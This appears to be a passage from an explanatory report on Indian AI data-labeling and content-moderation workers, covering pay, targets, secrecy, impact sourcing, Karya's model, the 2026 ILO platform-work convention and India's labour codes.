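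AFP's figure of at least 200,000 village and small-town workers comes from Scry AI, an American company, and AFP did not explain how Scry AI arrived at it. The workforce may have nearly tripled since 2020, or the two organizations may have counted differently. India's labor force survey can't show which explanation is right because its list of occupations includes data entry clerks but has no category for AI data work.

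NASSCOM also made the forecast of one million workers by 2030, writing that the industry had the potential to engage "up to" that many, including part-timers. In the same forecast, NASSCOM expected the market to exceed $7 billion. Grand View Research, a market research firm, expects only $490 million in 2030, according to Outlook Business. Divided among a million people, that would be $490 each for the year, less than two months of NextWealth's lowest wage, even if vendors had no other costs. One of the two forecasts must be badly wrong, unless almost all of the million work only occasionally or NASSCOM and Grand View define the market very differently. Sudesh Prasad, a policy analyst, told Mohan that NASSCOM's projection "could be inflated".

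### Targets, secrecy and abusive videos

Some vendors set much tighter targets than the ones GlobalLogic's raters described. Workers in the outsourcing centers that BehanBox covered had to finish 120 tasks an hour, or one every 30 seconds, and to draw and label a box in under six seconds. These tasks are smaller than checking a chatbot's answer, but they can still require judgment. One worker had to tell the red cap of a Dr Pepper bottle from the red cap of a Coke bottle.

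At Anolytics, employees hand their phones to a guard on arrival and get 30 minutes for lunch. One said that if they come back a minute late, a shared spreadsheet turns red and they get a reprimand. A 19-year-old told ThePrint that taking three days of leave in a row meant instant dismissal. Cogito confirmed the phone rule, which it said protects clients' data, but denied the dismissal rule and said workers can take leave with a manager's approval. Both accounts could be accurate if team leaders threaten penalties that aren't in the written policy.

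Many workers can't count on their jobs lasting. Muskan expected her recording work to last three to six months, so her family put off paying for Wi-Fi and she used mobile data. Staying in the same job can also be a problem. Beena spent two years at a labeling company in Hyderabad without a promotion, and asked for a certificate showing only one year because she thought two would look like stagnation.

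Secrecy agreements keep workers from describing their work, and vendors often tell them little about it. Sunita Kumari had worked at iMerit for nine years and led a team when Mehrotra met her, but she still didn't know what the labels were for.

These agreements do the most harm in content moderation, where workers review posts and videos so that platforms can remove the worst and train models to block them. In 2026 Anuj Behal reported in the Guardian on Indian women who do this work, many of them from home. According to The Week's summary, they see about 800 videos a day, many of which show sexual assault, child abuse or graphic violence. That is about one video every 36 seconds over an eight-hour shift. The women have little mental health support, and their contracts often stop them from telling even family or friends what they have watched.

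Moderators don't seem to be paid more for the danger. Those in Hyderabad earned less than £8 a day in 2023, according to Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions*, which summarizes an earlier Guardian story. That is at most about $260 a month, within the $200 to $300 that Context reports for ordinary labeling at vendors. The company's wellness coaches did little more than temporarily move distressed workers to a milder queue.

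Targets also affect the moderators' decisions. In an interview quoted by BehanBox, one 28-year-old told a researcher that they would never recommend pushing a post lower in people's feeds, because that takes longer than removing it.

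## Is the work an opportunity or precarious labor?

Some vendors present data labeling as a social good as well as a business. This is usually called impact sourcing, the practice of deliberately outsourcing work to people with few other job prospects. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) gives marginalized rural communities and people with disabilities as examples.

Unlike an ordinary low-cost outsourcing vendor, which hires whoever does the work best for the money, an impact sourcer should sometimes choose an applicant with no other job offers over one who has some. Clients still buy the labels and can reject them, so impact sourcing isn't charity. The two kinds of vendor can look identical from the outside, since hiring in small towns saves money whatever the motive.

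The case for the work is that the jobs reach people who would otherwise lack them, pay better than local alternatives, build skills that lead to better work, and are secure and safe. Some of these claims can be true of a job while others are false. A job can also be both an opportunity and precarious. For example, a six-month contract without benefits may still be the best job a worker can get. Calling a job an opportunity compares it with the worker's alternatives, while calling it precarious describes its terms, meaning insecure hours, pay or tenure, and little legal protection.

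### Who gets the jobs

iMerit and NextWealth both say they bring technology jobs to small-town graduates, and especially to women who might otherwise have to move to a big city. For a woman whose family won't let her live alone in Bengaluru, a nearby office could be the difference between a salary and none.

But a job that requires a degree excludes many of the people with the fewest prospects. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Google Research in Bengaluru, interviewed 25 annotators in India between December 2020 and July 2021. They also interviewed 10 industry experts, mostly managers of annotation work in several countries, and 12 AI practitioners abroad who use the labels. All 25 annotators had engineering or technology degrees and said employers required one. One manager said requiring a degree is a quick way to screen out applicants who can't follow English instructions or use a computer.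 The researchers objected that the requirement shuts out people who could do the job.

The study probably overstates how common degrees are among annotators, because an agency found the participants, the interviews were in English, and most participants labeled images for the car industry. ThePrint met a 19-year-old at Anolytics, who would be too young to have finished most degrees.

Vendors can fairly reply that graduates need jobs too. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes a workforce of educated young people who can't find suitable work at home. So the jobs do reach people who lack good alternatives, though often not the most excluded.

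The number of women on a vendor's payroll doesn't show much about social benefit by itself. In *Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI*, Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli (2024) studied the data team at PriceWise, their name for an ordinary Bengaluru startup that sells price comparisons. Eight of their 20 interviewees were women, roughly the same proportion as on the team. To show a social benefit, a vendor would need to know what its employees would be doing otherwise.

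### Better pay than what?

Kanakaraj S., a student in rural Karnataka, told Billy Perrigo of Time in 2023 that occasional farm labor paid 350 rupees a day. Even 26 such days a month would bring in 9,100 rupees, or about $110. NextWealth's lowest monthly wage is two and a half times that, and the work is indoors. Anolytics' lowest wage, 10,000 rupees, is 10% higher than the farm pay, and its workers have to live near Delhi. For an engineering graduate, the fairer comparison is an entry-level software job, which many annotators had hoped to get.

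Monthly wages also don't reflect long hours. The annotators in Wang and colleagues' study usually spent eight to ten hours a day on tasks, sometimes twelve, and those asked about extra hours said they got no extra pay. Someone paid for eight hours who works ten earns 20% less per hour. Vendors tended to raise the daily target once most people could meet it. One annotator's target went from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. People who consistently met their targets got praise in a meeting or an email, but no bonus.

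A vendor that paid more might lose clients, since all 12 AI practitioners ranked cost and quality as their top two concerns. But Manu Chopra, who co-founded the data nonprofit Karya, thinks there is room to pay more. At a labeling center in Mumbai, he met men earning 30 rupees an hour, under 40 cents, for data that he said sold for at least ten times as much. Some of that difference covers other costs, but it was large enough that Chopra decided to try another model.

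### Karya pays well for very few hours

Karya, which launched in Bengaluru in 2021, pays at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. Its workers mostly record or transcribe Indian languages on their phones, and they receive the proceeds when Karya resells their data. Chandrika, a 30-year-old teacher, had 184 rupees in the bank when she started. She read Kannada aloud for about six hours and earned 2,570 rupees ($31), roughly what she had left from a month of teaching after bus fares.

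The project offered only six hours of work, and every worker Perrigo met on it had finished all 1,287 available tasks. Karya caps each person's earnings at $1,500 so that others get a turn, but reaching the cap at $5 an hour would take 300 hours, and Chopra acknowledged that none of Karya's 30,000 workers had done it. The nonprofit had paid them nearly $800,000 in wages altogether, an average of about $27 each, or little more than five hours' work. NextWealth's lowest-paid employee earns ten times that average in a month. Karya had also distributed $116,000 in resale royalties to around 4,000 people, an average of about $29 each, but none of the workers Perrigo met had received any.

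Karya does much better on who gets the work. When it opened the app to everyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. It now relies on local nonprofits to give access codes to people who need the money most. This is much closer to the idea of impact sourcing than requiring an engineering degree.

It is less clear that the work leads to further opportunities. Karya tells people from the start that this isn't a permanent job. One woman said that recording sentences about tuberculosis had taught her things she could use in health surveys, but reading one's own language aloud isn't a new skill. Karya's pay is best understood as a well-targeted cash supplement, which can matter a great deal to a family in debt but doesn't replace a wage.

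Karya isn't proof that an ordinary vendor could pay $5 an hour, either. It sells data at the market rate, but grants covered the salaries of all 24 of its full-time staff. Chopra said the bottleneck was too few clients, not too few workers, and wanted to reach 100 million people by 2030. Paying each of them the full $1,500 would cost $150 billion, while the forecast that Perrigo cited for the whole AI data industry in 2030 was $17 billion. At that scale, most people would have to get far less than the cap. (These are 2023 figures, and Karya may offer more hours now.)

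### Skills and promotion

Vendors train people, sometimes for months, and promotion can come quickly. Of Wang and colleagues' 25 annotators, 22 had moved up at least once, typically to checking other people's labels after about six months. Only two had risen above senior quality checker. More than half had seen annotation as a first step toward engineering jobs in AI, and employers encouraged this belief by testing applicants' programming, though none of the 25 ever needed to code as an annotator. One got into data science, thanks to online courses he had taken.

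The PriceWise study helps explain why moving up is so hard. Chandhiramowuli spent six weeks in 2021 as an intern on the data team, which checks whether products on different shopping sites are the same. Kishore, one of the first people on the team, sat with the developers after finishing his own work to learn to code, and he became a senior data engineer. He credited hard work, and he did work 16 or 17 hours a day, but he also had developers in the same room. Once PriceWise had a couple of hundred employees, data workers no longer sat with the developers.

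The job also became narrower as the software improved, and workers spent more of their time confirming or rejecting its matches. They did this in a tool that only PriceWise used, so expertise in it was worth little elsewhere. Hansika, an analyst with an engineering degree, said it was hard to find a technical job after two years of work that employers didn't consider technical.

Both studies could be too pessimistic about where the work leads, because most of their interviewees were still doing it or looking for more of it. Someone who had used the salary to train as a nurse wouldn't appear in such a sample. Managers told Wang and colleagues about former annotators who had opened grocery shops. PriceWise's analysts also thought time at a formal AI company would help them more than similar gig work. Still, there is better evidence that people learn to label well than that labeling gets them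 a better job.

### Security and safety

A vendor's employees usually have a fixed salary, and some have a pension and insurance, which platform freelancers lack. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli call the PriceWise jobs "not so precarious" for this reason. That describes only part of the team, because PriceWise had begun hiring through a staffing agency. The agency's workers heard that they could become permanent in about six months, but at least four had waited more than a year.

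Managers told Wang and colleagues that annotators typically stay at a firm for 12 to 18 months, but 14 of the 25 annotators had worked in the industry for more than 18 months. Some move between firms by choice, and others because a project ends. About a third had lost a job during the pandemic, but both research teams did their interviews then, when job losses were probably unusually common.

Most labeling is tedious rather than dangerous, but content moderation can do lasting harm, even at companies with a social mission. Sama, an outsourcing company with operations in Kenya, began as a nonprofit fighting poverty and later became a for-profit business that marketed itself as ethical. Some of its Kenyan workers on ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour, and many told Perrigo that the material had traumatized them. US contractors on ChatGPT earned around $15 an hour, according to GIZ. Sama's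 late founder argued in 2018 that higher wages could disrupt local economies. Karya, by contrast, turned down four offers of moderation work that would have exposed its workers to traumatizing material.

Experts on South Asia told GIZ's researchers that platforms widely misclassify data workers as independent contractors, which leaves them without a minimum wage or benefits. They also said the work gets far less public debate there than in Africa, where moderators' lawsuits against Meta have drawn attention to it. Because GIZ's report draws on consultations and earlier research, it is more useful for identifying problems than for measuring them. Many of its worst cases come from Kenya and the Philippines, and its findings about freelancers on platforms may not apply to iMerit's employees.

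### The 2026 convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labor standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work on June 12, 2026, by a vote of 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026), the treaty covers online work such as data labeling and content moderation.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would require countries that ratify it to classify workers mainly by how they actually work and get paid. This could help freelancers whose contracts call them independent even though a platform controls almost everything they do. Employees must get at least the minimum wage, if there is one, but governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. Platform workers' social security must be no worse than that of other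 workers with the same status, which may not help a freelancer much if other freelancers have almost none.

Under the convention, workers can ask for a written explanation when an automated system makes a decision that harms their access to work. If the system withholds their pay or blocks their account, they can also ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement". These rules don't apply when a human client refuses to pay for a spreadsheet because of one mistake. The convention also requires prompt payment of what is already due under a law or contract, but it doesn't create a general right to pay for time spent waiting for tasks.

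Workers could also leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an "imminent and serious danger" to their health. De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that this should protect online workers from harmful content. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, may be reading the text generously. A moderator whose health worsens over months of watching abusive videos might struggle to show that the danger was imminent.

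Freelancers who get tasks through an app are the clearest case for coverage. According to GIZ's report, Uber began a pilot in September 2025 that lets drivers in 12 Indian cities label data for extra income, so some of them now do both kinds of platform work. Vendor employees are a harder case, because coverage depends on how the vendor is classified. A vendor could count as a platform if it uses automated decision-making to organize the work, or as an intermediary if it supplies workers to a platform. The arrangement in the offices that Wang and colleagues describe, where a team leader hands out each day's images and a person checks them, may fall outside both definitions. Governments could also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers.

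India doesn't appear to have ratified the convention. Its government delegate abstained from the vote on it, while its employer and worker delegates voted in favor, according to Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws*. Shashi Tharoor, an opposition member of parliament, called the abstention a "national disgrace". The convention takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so it can't bind any country before June 2027.

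### India's labor codes

India has merged 29 national labor laws into four codes, which the government presents as simpler for employers and better for workers, according to IANS's *India highlights success of new labour reforms at ILO conference in Geneva* (2026). A vendor's salaried staff should come under the codes' ordinary rules for employees, whether or not the convention covers them. Employers might still break those rules, and a job can pay the minimum wage without leading to a career.

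Freelancers have less protection. The Code on Social Security treats gig and platform workers as a separate group and provides for a welfare fund, but the fund still wasn't operating in July 2026, according to Civilsdaily's *India’s refusal to uphold a global gig work law* (2026), which summarizes an op-ed in The Hindu. The government also runs e-Shram, a register that connects informal workers, including gig workers, with welfare programs. About 318 million informal workers of all kinds had registered by mid-July, according to Webindia123's *"National disgrace"* (2026), but registering doesn't give a freelancer a minimum wage or a way to challenge a rejected task.

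### Bansal's own views

Bansal is not known to have said whether data labeling is a good opportunity for Indian workers. The closest she has come is the premise of her 2022 fellowship project, that a glitch in an app can change a gig worker's life if no human steps in. That premise supports human review of automated decisions, which the convention would require, but it isn't about whether labeling jobs pay enough or lead to better ones.

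Others use Bansal's reporting in this debate. GIZ's report cites it for the claim that hundreds of Google's workers lost their jobs "for protesting" pay and insecurity. That claim is stronger than WIRED's headline, so it shouldn't be attributed to Bansal.
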